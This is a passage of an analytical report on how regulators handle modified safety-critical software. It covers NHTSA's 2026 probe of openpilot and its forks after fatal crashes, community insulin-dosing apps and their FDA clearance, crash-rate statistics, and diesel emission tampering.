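On 21 September 2026, NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation opened Preliminary Evaluation PE26007. It covers openpilot and about 30,000 devices from the last three generations of comma.ai's hardware, the comma three, comma 3X and comma four. NHTSA had learned of five crashes through reports under the General Order, a consumer complaint and its own inquiries to police. Two of the crashes killed three people in total, and four injured eleven others, some seriously.

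Lambert matched four of the five report numbers to NHTSA's public crash data. The fifth, 30351-1807, was missing from the published files. Three of the crashes are known in some detail:

| Date and place | Car with a comma device | What it hit | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025, Missouri | 2020 Honda Accord, at about 82 mph | A vehicle ahead on a motorway | Serious injuries |
| February 2026, Ascension Parish, Louisiana | 2022 Toyota RAV4 | A stopped police car | Two passengers killed |
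| July 2026, near Mona, Utah | 2021 Toyota Corolla, at about 56 mph | A stopped saloon car | Details not published |

The Louisiana crash has the clearest evidence of a fork. comma.ai reported that the device appeared to be running third-party software, which IT之家, drawing on TechCrunch, identifies as FrogPilot. State police had described a February crash that seems to be the same one. Officers from the town of Gonzales, who were handling an earlier accident, had left an empty, fully marked patrol car in the left lane with its warning lights on. The RAV4 ran into it, and two people in the RAV4's back seat died.

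If the police account and the crash report describe the same event, the other fatal crash killed one person. That crash is probably the one missing from the public data, because Lambert found only one fatal crash among the four he matched.

In Missouri, the driver had set the cruise control to 80 mph and fallen asleep, according to a police report and court papers that Honda cited. 汽车商业评论 asks why driver monitoring did not stop the car from continuing at speed. The answer depends on whether monitoring was on, whether it detected that the driver was asleep, and what it could do in response. If openpilot controlled only the steering, it could sound a warning or stop steering, but stopping steering at 82 mph with the driver asleep may be even more dangerous.

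Blame also depends on how openpilot and the car divided the work. If the Accord was running the ordinary release of openpilot, Honda's own cruise control might have been the system that failed to slow it. It might instead have been openpilot if the car was running a development version, with Honda's emergency braking switched off. The published facts fit both explanations, which would lead investigators to different companies.

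IT之家 reports that neither comma.ai nor Hotz, who withdrew from the company's daily business in 2022, had answered a request for comment by 27 September. The investigation has made no visible progress since. NHTSA can close a preliminary evaluation without action or upgrade it to an engineering analysis, the usual step before it presses for a recall. The ten newest investigations in NHTSA's database, opened between 23 October and 19 November, do not include an upgrade of PE26007.

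### What NHTSA has confirmed and what it suspects

NHTSA has confirmed relatively little. According to Lambert, it found that the comma system was "on or engaged" in "multiple crashes", which may not mean all five. "On or engaged" also covers a device that was only recording video while the driver or the factory system controlled the car.

NHTSA's central allegation, still unconfirmed, is that openpilot "may not have adequately detected or responded to" vehicles in its lane. This is based on an early review of the data. Failing to detect a vehicle and failing to respond to it adequately would be different faults, and a higher limit on braking could help only with the second. A third possibility is that the software had no control over the brakes at all.

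The speeds in the table may not be speeds at impact, because the form that companies fill in has asked for the car's speed before the crash. If the figures come from that field, they don't show that the cars failed to brake, even in Missouri, where the reported speed was slightly above the cruise setting.

Besides the software's performance, NHTSA aims to evaluate the "safeguards that are intended to ensure safe operation", as quoted in Carscoops' *NHTSA Is Probing An Aftermarket Self-Driving Device After Three Deaths* (2026). These would include driver monitoring. NHTSA's opening document quotes comma.ai's advertising of "hands free driving for the car you already have" and of software that can drive for hours without intervention. The advertising is relevant because of the 2016 bulletin, since a company that advertises hours of driving without intervention will find it harder to argue that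 nobody could foresee an inattentive driver.

NHTSA also wants to know whether drivers were running modified forks of openpilot, according to *NHTSA Investigates Comma AI Openpilot After Fatal Crashes*, which Castillo (2026) wrote for fellow owners of Rivian electric cars. Castillo cites an unverified report from owners' forums that openpilot relied on Rivian's own radar to keep its distance from the car ahead. If that is right, comma.ai and the carmaker share even the task of detecting that car, and investigators would have to work out who does what for each model and release.

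### Who could recall a fork?

If NHTSA found a defect in the official version of openpilot, comma.ai would have to tell owners and fix it. The fix would almost certainly be a software update, because replacing 30,000 devices at $999 each would cost around $30 million and comma.ai has only a few dozen employees.

A driving system can be recalled separately from the car it is installed in. Waymo installs its system in cars that other companies build and runs them as driverless taxis. In December 2025 it filed recall 25E084 because its taxis sometimes drove past stopped school buses. The E means that the recall covers equipment rather than vehicles. Waymo had already updated the software on every affected car by 17 November 2025. NHTSA later found that most of the incidents it had identified happened after that date, and on 6 November 2026 it opened an inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate.

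In December 2023, Tesla told NHTSA that it disagreed with the agency's analysis of Autopilot but would send out an update with more warnings and controls (Carrier Management, 2024). The update was issued as a recall covering about 2 million vehicles. By April 2024, WardsAuto reported, NHTSA was investigating whether it had been sufficient.

Waymo and Tesla could send their fixes to the affected cars, but comma.ai could not send one to a device running a fork, because such a device gets its updates from the fork's maintainers.

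NHTSA might argue that the device itself is defective because it accepts unsafe software. comma.ai could reply that its rules forbid forks from weakening driver monitoring, and that computer makers aren't normally responsible for every program their customers install. That reply would be less convincing from comma.ai than from a laptop maker, because comma.ai sells the device for controlling cars and allows custom software on it. 汽车商业评论 suggests a sensible division of responsibility, in which the modifier may be responsible for a fault in a feature the fork added, while comma.ai may still be responsible for one in the driving network or safety code the fork inherited. In the Louisiana crash, someone would first have to find out whether the fault was in an added feature or in the inherited code.

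The fork's maintainer is the person best placed to fix the code, and many devices would install the corrected version at their next update. But it is unclear whether a court would treat an unpaid programmer who gives code away as a manufacturer under the statute. A volunteer also has no list of owners to notify and no money to pay penalties. If NHTSA pressed too hard, the maintainer might delete the project. That would stop new downloads from the original page, but existing cars would keep running the faulty version, and the person best placed to fix it would be gone.

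Toyota could not help much either, because a recall covers defects in what Toyota made, not a faulty computer that an owner chose to add. Owners also have no general federal duty to accept a recall repair.

comma.ai could solve much of this by making the device reject any program without a digital signature from an approved maintainer. Every version on the road would then have somebody behind it who could issue a fix. 汽车商业评论 recognises the price of such control, which is that users and outside developers would lose much of their freedom to change the software. A milder measure would be a tamper-resistant log of the software version, the functions in use and the warnings given. It would prevent no crashes directly, but NHTSA would not have to begin each investigation by asking what had been driving the car.

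### Factory systems that hit stationary vehicles

Factory systems have the same weakness. *Highway Investigation Report HIR-26-02* (2026) covers two fatal crashes involving Ford Mustang Mach-E cars in early 2024. It was published by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends changes but has no power to regulate. Both cars were using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free Level 2 system for motorways, and both hit stationary vehicles. The first crash, in San Antonio, killed the driver of a stopped Honda.

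In the second crash, in Philadelphia, a Hyundai Elantra and a Toyota Prius were stopped in the left lane. Moments before the Ford reached them, the driver of another car swerved around them, lost control and hit the barriers farther on. The Ford then struck the stopped cars and pushed them into a passing Corolla. NTSB investigators found no record that either the driver or the system braked or steered before the impact. The drivers of the Elantra and the Prius died, and the Ford's driver had minor injuries.

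BlueCruise was only partly to blame. The NTSB also listed alcohol-impaired driving among the safety issues in its report, and the car that swerved shows that the vehicles were hard to avoid even for a driver who had seen them. But Level 2 systems are supposed to be safe because a driver is watching the road, and BlueCruise's monitoring did not ensure that the driver was. The NTSB criticised the limits of driver monitoring and the way Ford had implemented the system. It also criticised NHTSA's oversight, including the lack of any federal requirement to record data about these systems.

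NHTSA had opened its own investigation of BlueCruise in April 2024 and upgraded it in January 2025. It reported that Ford had designed the system not to respond to stationary objects when the car is travelling at 62 mph or more, to avoid braking for things that weren't there. openpilot addresses the same problem by capping braking instead.

This comparison reveals a problem with certifying add-ons the way Europe certifies replacement brake pads, by matching them against the original part. An add-on could perform as well as the factory system it replaced and still fail to stop for a parked police car, so a useful standard would have to specify the required stopping performance.

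The BlueCruise crashes do not show whether openpilot is as safe as Ford's system. Counts of two and five crashes mean little without the distance each fleet travelled, and investigators learned of the crashes in different ways. The BlueCruise crashes are clearly easier to investigate. Ford built the car, wrote the software and knew which version was installed, so the NTSB could establish that BlueCruise was on once it had the data. In the openpilot crashes, NHTSA has to work out who wrote the software before it can judge how well the software performed.

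The NTSB's proposals would not necessarily close that gap. One of its recommendations to NHTSA concerns what manufacturers must install in new passenger vehicles capable of Level 2 driving. Such a rule would not cover a device that an owner adds to a five-year-old Corolla, unless NHTSA extended the rule to aftermarket equipment.

### Bills in Congress

The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, the main federal bill on self-driving cars, would not fill the gap either. As introduced in the House of Representatives, it would require developers of automated driving systems to prepare a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe. In American usage, "automated driving system" covers Levels 3 to 5, at which the system performs the whole driving task for at least part of a journey. openpilot is a Level 2 system, so neither its maker nor the author of a fork would need a safety case.

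The ADAS Functionality and Integrity Act, which SEMA supports, comes closer to the aftermarket. It deals mainly with whether factory cameras and sensors still work after a modification such as raised suspension. That would help workshops that lift trucks, but the bill sets no test for a device that takes over the steering. Congress could cover such devices fairly easily by extending the safety-case requirement to Level 2 equipment that a company sells separately from the car. A free fork would still raise the same difficulty as in a recall, because the law would need to name someone to prepare the case.

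## The trial and clearance of community-built insulin dosing software

Loop is a free iPhone app that volunteers wrote to control insulin pumps made by other companies. In 2018 the non-profit Tidepool took on the code and began turning it into a medical device. Tidepool prepared the case for clearance, which the FDA granted in January 2023. Researchers have also tested a similar community program in a randomised trial, and openpilot has nothing comparable.

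### How the software chooses a dose

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. Too little insulin can cause ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. Too much causes hypoglycaemia, or low blood glucose, which can lead to seizures, unconsciousness and death. Many people wear a pump that delivers a steady "basal" flow of insulin, and take larger doses, called boluses, for meals. A separate sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes. Without automation, the wearer has to read the sensor and adjust the pump.

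In the early 2010s, technically skilled patients frustrated by manufacturers' slow pace began building their own tools. They shared these for free under the slogan #WeAreNotWaiting, as Downey and colleagues recount. Loop followed in 2015. It first worked with Medtronic pumps that accepted unsecured remote commands (Lum, Bailey and colleagues, 2021, *A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop*). A small radio device called a RileyLink carries messages between the phone and the pump, much as openpilot's harness carries messages to the car.

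Every five minutes, Loop forecasts the user's glucose from recent readings, the insulin still active in the body and the carbohydrates the user has entered. It then raises or lowers the basal flow. Suppose a woman's glucose is steady at 160 mg/dL and her target is 105. One unit of insulin lowers her glucose by 50 mg/dL, and half a unit from an earlier dose has yet to act. In simplified form, the forecast is

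160 − (0.5 × 50) = 135 mg/dL.

That is 30 above her target, so she needs another 30 ÷ 50 = 0.6 units. Loop would raise the basal flow by 1.2 units an hour, which delivers 0.6 units in half an hour, and would recalculate when the next reading arrived.

The user sets a maximum basal rate and a maximum bolus. The app also has a glucose safety limit, and if current or forecast glucose is below it, the app stops the basal flow and recommends no bolus. In Tidepool's version, this threshold rises towards the end of the six-hour forecast. With a safety limit of 75 and a target of 105, the threshold stays at 75 for three hours and then climbs to 105. A forecast of 80 in two hours would still permit some insulin, but a forecast of 80 in six hours would count against giving more.

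These limits are part of the dosing app, whereas openpilot's limiter runs on a separate microcontroller. Doing nothing is also less safe in insulin dosing than comma.ai considers it to be in driving. Nobody can take back a dose of insulin, and a pump that stops for too long can cause ketoacidosis. If the pump loses contact with the phone, it returns to its ordinary basal programme.

The dosing software is control software and mostly not machine learning. Loop applies fixed formulas to settings that each user enters. It makes short-term adjustments for the recent trend in glucose and for recent errors in its forecasts, without training a model. The case is still relevant to modified AI systems because outsiders changed what safety-critical equipment does, and anyone can publish another fork. A regulator then had to decide who would be responsible for the code and for later changes to it. The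 engineering is easier than for a retrained model because a programmer can work out from the formulas what a new setting will do.

### The CREATE trial

The strongest evidence for community-built software comes from CREATE, a randomised trial that Burnside and colleagues published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2022. The trial ran for 24 weeks at four sites in New Zealand, with 48 children and 49 adults aged 7 to 70. The *Review of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems for Type 1 Diabetes* describes it as open-label, meaning that participants knew which treatment they had. Of the 97 participants, 44 used a modified version of AndroidAPS, a phone app with a dosing algorithm from the community project OpenAPS. The other 53 used a pump and a glucose sensor without automated dosing.

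The main measure was the share of time that glucose stayed between 70 and 180 mg/dL. It rose from 61.2 to 71.2 per cent in the automated group and fell from 57.7 to 54.5 per cent in the other. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 9.2 to 18.8), or about 3 hours 20 minutes a day. Neither group had any severe hypoglycaemia or ketoacidosis. Two people left the automated group because of connection problems.

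The trial showed a large, clear benefit but was too small to provide much evidence about rare harms. Forty-four people followed for 24 weeks provide about 20 person-years of data. None of them had severe hypoglycaemia, but the true rate could still be as high as about 15 per 100 person-years, at 95 per cent confidence. The control group had no automated dosing, so the trial could not establish whether community software is as good as a commercial system.

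Later studies address that comparison, though less rigorously. Nanayakkara and colleagues ran a four-week crossover trial of AndroidAPS, in which each participant tried both treatments. Wilkinson and de Bock (2023), in *Analysis of "Hybrid Closed Loop Using a Do-It-Yourself Artificial Pancreas System"*, judged the results similar to those of commercial systems and saw no safety concerns, but the trial had only 20 participants, and de Bock had worked on CREATE. Hejla, Hawke and colleagues (September 2026), in *Open-source automated insulin delivery shows comparable glycemic outcomes*, found similar glucose control with community and commercial systems among people aged 19 or under in British Columbia who had used one or the other for at least six months. However, families chose their own systems, and those willing to build one may also manage diabetes unusually well.

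### The observational study of Loop

CREATE did not test Loop, which uses a different algorithm. The main evidence for Loop is a study by Lum and colleagues, who followed 558 new users in the United States for six months. The participants were aged 1 to 71 and set up the app themselves or with help from the community. Their time in range rose from 67 to 73 per cent, and their average HbA1c, a blood measure of glucose over roughly three months, fell from 6.8 to 6.5 per cent.

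During the study, 35 people had 51 episodes of severe hypoglycaemia, or 18.7 per 100 person-years. Participants had reported a rate of 181 per 100 person-years for the three months before. The two rates are not really comparable, because the earlier one relies on memory, while the study used weekly prompts and counted only episodes that the researchers confirmed. Some people may also have started Loop because they had had a few bad months, and would probably have improved somewhat anyway.

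Missing data could also make Loop look better than it is. The researchers excluded 241 of the 799 people who enrolled, nearly all because they had supplied too little data or none. Another 62 stopped sending data for unknown reasons, and some may have given up on the app. The participants were also unusual. About 91 per cent were white, 70 per cent had household incomes of at least $100,000, and most already had good glucose control.

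Lum and colleagues attributed one of the 51 episodes to Loop. Tidepool later drew on the same study in its submission to the FDA and attributed no episodes among new users to Loop, even over a longer period. Whether software caused an episode is evidently a matter of judgement. The user may have miscounted the carbohydrates in a meal or gone for a run, making the app's dose wrong for a reason the app could not detect.

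### The 2019 warning

In May 2019, while Lum and colleagues were still enrolling participants, the FDA warned patients and clinicians against using diabetes devices it had not authorised. The warning covered both whole systems and combinations of devices that their makers had not designed to work together. These combinations could produce wrong glucose readings or unsafe doses, and nobody had properly evaluated the risks of combining the devices.

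The agency cited one serious case, in which a patient using unauthorised sensor and dosing systems received an insulin overdose and needed medical attention. Healthcare Purchasing News' *FDA Safety Communication* (2019) adds that the patient's device took the signal from an authorised sensor and converted it to a glucose value with an unauthorised algorithm. A dosing program can work as written and still give a dangerous dose if the glucose reading is too high. Testing the dosing code alone would not catch that, so a certificate has to cover the sensor too.

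One report does not show how often such accidents happen, especially since people who build their own systems may not tell the FDA about them. In its warning, the FDA advised patients to discuss authorised options with their doctors, but did not forbid them to use what they had built. It acknowledged that they might do so out of preference or because of cost.

### What Tidepool had to add and restrict

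The FDA also created a procedure that a community project could use. In December 2019 it authorised Tandem's Control-IQ, the first dosing controller that could be paired with other companies' devices. Healio's *FDA authorizes marketing of first interoperable insulin dosing controller* (2019) explains that later controllers could go through 510(k) review, in which an applicant shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale.

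Tidepool hired some of Loop's developers. Its chief executive told T1D Exchange that Tidepool brought the community's code into its existing quality management system. MedTech Dive reports that the Helmsley Charitable Trust and JDRF, a diabetes charity, together contributed $6 million. Tidepool applied in December 2020, and the review took 767 days (510k Database's *K203689 Tidepool Loop*).

Tidepool kept the dosing algorithm the same but narrowed the conditions for using it. The FDA's decision summary, which the consultancy Innolitics reproduces, limits the app to people aged six or over who have type 1 diabetes and a prescription, and to two brands of insulin. It rules out use with several other diabetes drugs and does not cover use during pregnancy, dialysis or critical illness. Users can set a glucose target only between 87 and 180 mg/dL and a safety limit only between 67 and 110 mg/dL.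 The app connects only to pumps and sensors that Tidepool has validated.

Tidepool also had to do much of the testing, documentation, and planning that a medical device requires. It traced each hazard to a safeguard, tested the app with 51 representative users, wrote training for patients and clinicians, and made the app keep timestamped records of its calculations and commands. It also had to plan how it would work with makers of connected devices, including who would investigate complaints and report injuries. According to Tidepool's own summary, filed with the clearance letter on another Innolitics page, more than 2,900 automated tests ran on every build. None of this work required a better algorithm, but a group of volunteers would have struggled to do it.

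Tidepool's clinical evidence was weaker than its documentation. Control-IQ had support from two randomised trials, with 168 and 101 participants. Tidepool relied on the observational study of community Loop, in which only 175 of the 872 participants fitted the approved conditions. The rest were too young, took other insulins or spent too much time outside the new limits on settings.

Among those 175, time in range rose from 62 to 70 per cent. They had 23 episodes of severe hypoglycaemia in six months, or 42.3 per 100 person-years, more than double the rate that Lum and colleagues found among new users in general. Only 14 people had these episodes, and several of them had a history of severe hypoglycaemia, so the higher rate does not show that the limits made Loop more dangerous, but the data do not show that they made it safer either. The FDA acknowledged that the study was too small to assess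 differences in rare harms and that its participants were mostly white, well educated and well off. It cleared the app and said it would order a further study after launch.

### A clearance without a pump

Tidepool had a cleared app in January 2023 but could not distribute it until a pump met the requirements in the clearance. The clearance named a specific sensor, the Dexcom G6, but only listed requirements for the pump. DiabetesWise reports that Medtronic and Tidepool abandoned a compatible pump that year and that Insulet put all its resources into its own Omnipod products. Volunteers had connected Loop to Medtronic and Insulet pumps without permission, but a certified product needed a pump maker willing to share information and responsibility.

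DEKA Research and Development solved this by building the algorithm into its own pump. It obtained a separate clearance for "DEKA Loop" on 13 March 2024, after 82 days, according to the 510(k) database.

| | Community Loop | Tidepool Loop | DEKA Loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers for it | No formal holder; users build the app themselves | Tidepool | DEKA |
| Where the algorithm runs | iPhone | iPhone | DEKA's pump |
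| Pumps | Those that volunteers have managed to connect | Those that meet Tidepool's agreed criteria | DEKA's own |
| Limits on targets | Wider settings possible | 87 to 180 mg/dL | 87 to 180 mg/dL |
| FDA clearance | None | January 2023 | March 2024 |

Sequel Med Tech sells the DEKA pump and algorithm as a system called twiist, which launched in July 2025 and is now available across the United States (HME News' *Sequel Med Tech's twiist now available nationwide*). The American Diabetes Association lists three compatible sensor families, from Dexcom, Abbott and Senseonics. Diabettech's *A "twiist" of Fate* estimates that twiist had 2,000 to 5,000 users in December 2025, though it calls its figures speculative. Orders of the RileyLink suggest that up to 9,000 people were using community Loop in early 2020.

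In October 2026, the FDA cleared twiist for adults with type 2 diabetes who take insulin. Bellini (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*, reports that in a 13-week trial of 307 such adults, time in range rose from 57 to 73 per cent with no severe hypoglycaemia. Sequel also plans to offer a second algorithm, Diabeloop's DBLG2, on the same pump, with a US launch in 2027. Diabeloop holds the FDA clearance for that algorithm, granted in December 2025. One pump can therefore run software from different companies, with each company responsible for its own.

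### What a trial of one version shows about the next

The CREATE trial's result applies to one build of AndroidAPS with one pump and one sensor, and volunteers have changed the program since. Lum and colleagues' participants used several variants of Loop, so their result is an average that might hide a variant that performed badly. How far either result applies to a later version depends on whether that version gives the same doses in the same circumstances.

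DEKA had to show that because it had rewritten Tidepool's program in another programming language and had no clinical trial of its own. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes how the company compared the two versions. It first tested every line of code side by side, then gave both versions 25 sets of inputs and compared their intermediate calculations and doses. Next it connected both to a simulated human body for 15 scenarios, each a day long, with meals, exercise and lost sensor signals. Finally, it ran both versions through about a million randomly generated days.

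The results were equivalent on 99.76 per cent of those days. DEKA reviewed each of the roughly 2,400 days on which they differed and attributed the differences to rounding, which had occasionally pushed a value across a fixed threshold and made the two simulations diverge. The FDA accepted this and let DEKA rely on Tidepool's clinical study, but it also carried over the doubts about that study. Because Tidepool's post-launch study had not begun, the FDA said it would order DEKA to run one too.

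This method works for a version that is supposed to behave identically. A fork designed to give larger corrections after meals would fail the comparison. The million simulated days would show where its doses differ, but someone would still need clinical evidence that those doses are safe. A new group of patients can require new evidence even if the software is the same, which is why the type 2 trial was necessary.

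### Does the clearance cover only a fixed version?

The FDA's clearance belongs to Tidepool and applies to Tidepool Loop. A common reading is that the FDA cleared one fixed version with an accountable holder and left every community version uncleared. That reading is right about the community versions. A patient who compiles community Loop at home does not have a cleared device, even if the formulas match. DEKA needed its own clearance for a program it had designed to behave identically.

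Tidepool can still change the cleared product within limits. The FDA reviewed Tidepool's procedures for adding pumps and sensors, and agreed that changes made under them would not need a new submission. This resembles a predetermined change control plan, although the 510(k) database lists no formal one. Tidepool may also make other changes that could not significantly affect safety or effectiveness, provided it reviews and documents them. A fork falls outside the clearance because its maintainer is not bound by Tidepool's procedures.

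The FDA had not reviewed the community version of Loop as a product, and it did not find that version unsafe. Nearly all the clinical evidence for the cleared version, however, came from people using the community one.

### Access and caution

Patients' most practical argument is that the cleared product excludes some of them. In Lum and colleagues' study, 67 of the 558 new users were under seven, and 9 per cent of those who reported their insulin took Fiasp, which Tidepool's clearance does not include. Waiting was also risky, because people with diabetes still had to choose doses, and doing so by hand is dangerous too. More than seven years passed between Loop's first version and the clearance, and another two and a half before anyone could buy a pump that ran the cleared software.

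Users also value choice and openness. JDRF, which helped fund Tidepool's work, wants people to be able to combine the pump, sensor and algorithm that suit them best. Braune, Hussain and Lal (2023) object in *The First Regulatory Clearance of an Open-Source Automated Insulin Delivery Algorithm* that companies keep their dosing algorithms secret even though these make life-and-death decisions. Anyone can inspect Loop's code. Few users could check it themselves, but they benefit if others do.

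The FDA's caution is strongest on combinations and on faults that appear later. Nobody can tell from published code that a particular sensor is reading too high, and a community project has no duty to investigate an overdose or warn every user. Most participants in the favourable studies were able and willing to set up a complicated system, so results could be worse among people who copied a friend's settings.

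On balance, the evidence supports both letting informed adults use well-established community versions and the FDA's refusal to treat those versions as certified. An adult who builds such a system mainly risks their own health, whereas someone who fits a steering computer to their car also puts other people on the road at risk without their consent. The case is harder for children, who made up at least two-fifths of the new users Lum and colleagues studied, because their parents took the risk on their behalf.

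## What field data show about modifications in use

Nobody has tested openpilot in a randomised trial, as researchers did with community insulin software, but its users have driven a long way. In late October 2026 comma.ai put the total at 414.6 million miles. The federal investigation includes two fatal crashes, so a rough estimate of the rate is

2 ÷ 4.146 ≈ 0.48 fatal crashes per 100 million miles.

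With so few crashes, the observed rate depends heavily on chance. The usual way to allow for this is to treat crashes as rare, independent events whose number follows a Poisson distribution. If the long-run average for this distance is λ crashes, the probability of exactly *k* crashes is e^(−λ) × λ^*k* ÷ *k*!. There is a 2.5 per cent chance of two or more crashes if the average is 0.24, and of two or fewer if it is 7.22. Dividing both averages by 4.146, the distance in hundreds of millions of miles, gives a 95 per cent range of about 0.06 to 1.7 crashes per 100 million miles.

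For comparison, NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026) counts 36,297 fatal crashes over 3,294 billion miles, or 1.10 per 100 million. The better-known figure of 1.19 counts deaths, and one crash can kill several people. openpilot's estimate is less than half the national rate, but the national rate is well inside the estimate's range. A fleet with the national rate would average 4.6 fatal crashes over 414.6 million miles and have two or fewer about one time in six.

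### Why the comparison proves little

The range accounts only for random variation, and not for the mismatch between the two rates, which don't count the same kind of crash over the same kind of driving.

NHTSA is investigating a suspected failure to respond to vehicles ahead, so its list is not a count of every fatal crash involving a car with a comma device. If such a car ran off the road or another driver hit it, the crash would be in the national statistics but probably not in the investigation. The national rate also counts a collision between two cars once, although it includes the miles driven by both. NHTSA's figures on drunk drivers imply that roughly 57,000 drivers were involved in fatal crashes in 2024, or about 1.7 per 100 million miles. That rate would be the right benchmark for a complete count of fatal crashes involving comma-equipped cars, but no such count exists.

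It is also unclear how many of the miles openpilot drove. When comma.ai's total was just over 100 million miles, the company said that openpilot had driven 56 per cent of them. If that share still holds, and openpilot was in control in both fatal crashes, the estimate rises to 0.86 and the range to 0.10–3.1. The second assumption is uncertain too, because Carscoops reports that the system was "powered on or engaged" in all five crashes, which does not establish that it was driving.

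Road type matters because people probably use openpilot mostly on motorways, where driving is easier. The Texas transport department's *Statewide Traffic Crash Rates 2025* (2026) gives 47 crashes per 100 million miles on rural interstates, 115 on rural farm-to-market roads and 303 on urban roads with four or more undivided lanes. A driver could therefore cut their crash rate to less than a sixth by switching from those urban roads to rural interstates, without any change in the car or in how well they drive. These figures cover crashes of all severities, so the ratio for fatal ones may differ.

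The national figure also includes motorcycles, lorries and old cars, none of which are typical of openpilot's fleet. Crashes involving drunk drivers caused 30 per cent of deaths in 2024. Buyers of a $999 driving computer are unlikely to be a random sample of drivers, and may be more or less careful than average. The national figure is also falling. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) estimates 0.99 deaths per 100 million miles for the first quarter of 2026, while openpilot's total includes miles from many earlier years.

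Crashes missing from the data could be enough to change the result, since three more fatal crashes would raise openpilot's estimate to 1.2, above the national rate. Even Ford, which built the whole car, was slow to learn of its two fatal BlueCruise crashes. Consumer Reports (2026) notes that Ford collected data from its cars remotely but had not designed that system to send crash data. Consumer Reports wants NHTSA to make any company that can receive such data responsible for finding and reporting crashes. The NTSB has recommended that new Level 2 cars automatically notify the manufacturer of reportable crashes and record whether the system was engaged and what warnings it gave.

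Finally, the estimate mixes different programs. The car in the Louisiana crash was apparently running FrogPilot, and IT之家 reports that NHTSA thinks forks may have been involved in other crashes. Excluding the Louisiana crash would halve the estimate for official openpilot, but the miles driven on forks would also have to be excluded, and comma.ai's total does not separate them. Some forks may send their data elsewhere, in which case the estimate would include their crashes but not their miles.

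Most of these problems probably make openpilot look safer than it is, though the missing fork miles make it look less safe. The data do not show whether openpilot is safer or more dangerous than ordinary driving. A better study would compare the same car models on the same kinds of road, with openpilot on and off, and count every crash. It would also have to account for drivers choosing when to switch the system on. Comma.ai may already have much of the data for such a study.

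### How many miles would be enough?

Even five perfect stops by the RAV4 on rollers would have left a failure rate of up to 45 per cent possible. In general, the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence is the failure rate *p* at which a system would pass all *n* trials only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

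*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

When a system completes every test run without failing, the rule of three estimates the upper limit on its failure rate by dividing three by the number of runs. After 300 successful stops in a row, for example, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that the system fails less than about 1 per cent of the time under those conditions. The approximation is poor for very small tests. For five runs, it gives an upper limit of 60 per cent instead of 45.

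The same rule works for driving if each mile counts as a trial. To show that the rate of fatal crashes is below 1.2 per 100 million miles, a fleet would have to drive 250 million miles (3 ÷ 1.2 × 100 million) without a fatal crash. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND similarly calculated 275 million miles for self-driving cars in 2016, using a slightly lower benchmark rate.

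Each fatal crash raises the requirement:

| Fatal crashes so far | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.2 per 100 million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 250 million |
| 1 | 395 million |
| 2 | 525 million |
| 3 | 646 million |

openpilot's 414.6 million miles would have been enough with one fatal crash but are not enough with two. This is so even if every mile is relevant and no crash is missing. (The table uses only an upper limit at 95 per cent confidence. The earlier range divides the remaining 5 per cent between both ends, so its upper end is a little higher.)

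### What survives a new release or a fork?

A fleet of 30,000 cars, each driving 12,000 miles a year, would cover 250 million miles in a little over eight months. If openpilot drove 56 per cent of the fleet's miles, it would need about 15 months to drive that far. comma.ai changes the software faster than that. It issued versions 0.9.7, 0.9.8 and 0.9.9 in about a year, and at least two of them had a new driving network. A fork with 1,000 users would need more than 20 years to reach 250 million miles, even if it drove every mile its users travelled.

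The way the networks learn to drive has changed fundamentally. According to *openpilot 0.11*, comma.ai switched in 2021 to networks that learned without using lane lines or other hand-coded features. In 2025 it replaced the hand-coded planning programs used in training with a learned model, and the learned video simulator followed in 2026. Miles driven in 2020 are therefore very weak evidence of whether the current network recognises a stopped lorry.

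Some of the older evidence still applies to a modified system. Millions of miles with the same wiring harness are good evidence that it rarely comes loose, whichever network is running. If a fork changes only the colours on the screen, nearly all the evidence should still apply, provided someone checks that nothing else changed. If a fork uses a new driving network, the evidence about the hardware still applies, but almost none of the evidence about how well the system drives does.

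comma.ai can't carry evidence over by showing that two versions behave identically, as DEKA did with its insulin software, because a network retrained to drive better is supposed to behave differently.

Fatal crashes are also too rare to give an early warning. Suppose a new release doubled openpilot's estimated rate, from 0.48 to 0.96 per 100 million miles. Over three months the fleet would cover about 90 million miles, with a 42 per cent chance of no fatal crash. comma.ai could replace the release before anyone noticed it was worse.

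A difference can be detected much sooner when the events being counted are more frequent. AAA (2025), the American motoring organisation, tested driver-assistance systems in traffic jams and recorded a notable event every 3.2 miles on average. Drivers had to intervene in 85 per cent of these events. The most common was an inadequate response to a car cutting in, which happened every 8.6 miles, followed by poor lane centring every 11.3 miles. At the average rate, a test of 320 miles would produce about 100 events. A new release that halved the rate would produce about 50, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

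Testers could repeat that comparison for every release and every popular fork, but nobody has shown how well interventions predict deaths. A system might handle cars cutting in at 10 mph and still fail to detect a parked police car when driving at 80. Counting interventions helps catch a bad release quickly, but testers would also need to test the rarer situations that kill people.

### Diesel pickups without emission controls

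Field data can also show whether people obey a rule. American law has long forbidden removing emission controls, and California offers a legal way to sell engine modifications that do not increase emissions. Many owners of diesel pickups wanted a "full delete", which no regulator would approve. It removes the filters and catalysts that clean the exhaust and adds new engine software so that the missing parts do not trigger faults.

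The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA 2020) estimated that people had removed the emission controls from more than 550,000 diesel pickups in a decade, about 15 per cent of those originally certified with them. The estimate drew on about five years of civil investigations into products used for such modifications. Over their lifetimes, these trucks would emit over 570,000 tons of excess nitrogen oxides, or about one ton each. Green Car Reports' *Illegal emissions tampering on diesel trucks is rampant* quotes the agency's comparison of the harm to air quality with that of adding more than 9 million compliant pickups to the roads, or about 16 for each altered truck.

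These figures cover only the cases EPA had investigated, and the agency did not present them as an estimate of how common tampering was. The true total was probably higher, since investigators are unlikely to have found every seller. But the figures relied partly on sales records, and some buyers may never have installed what they bought.

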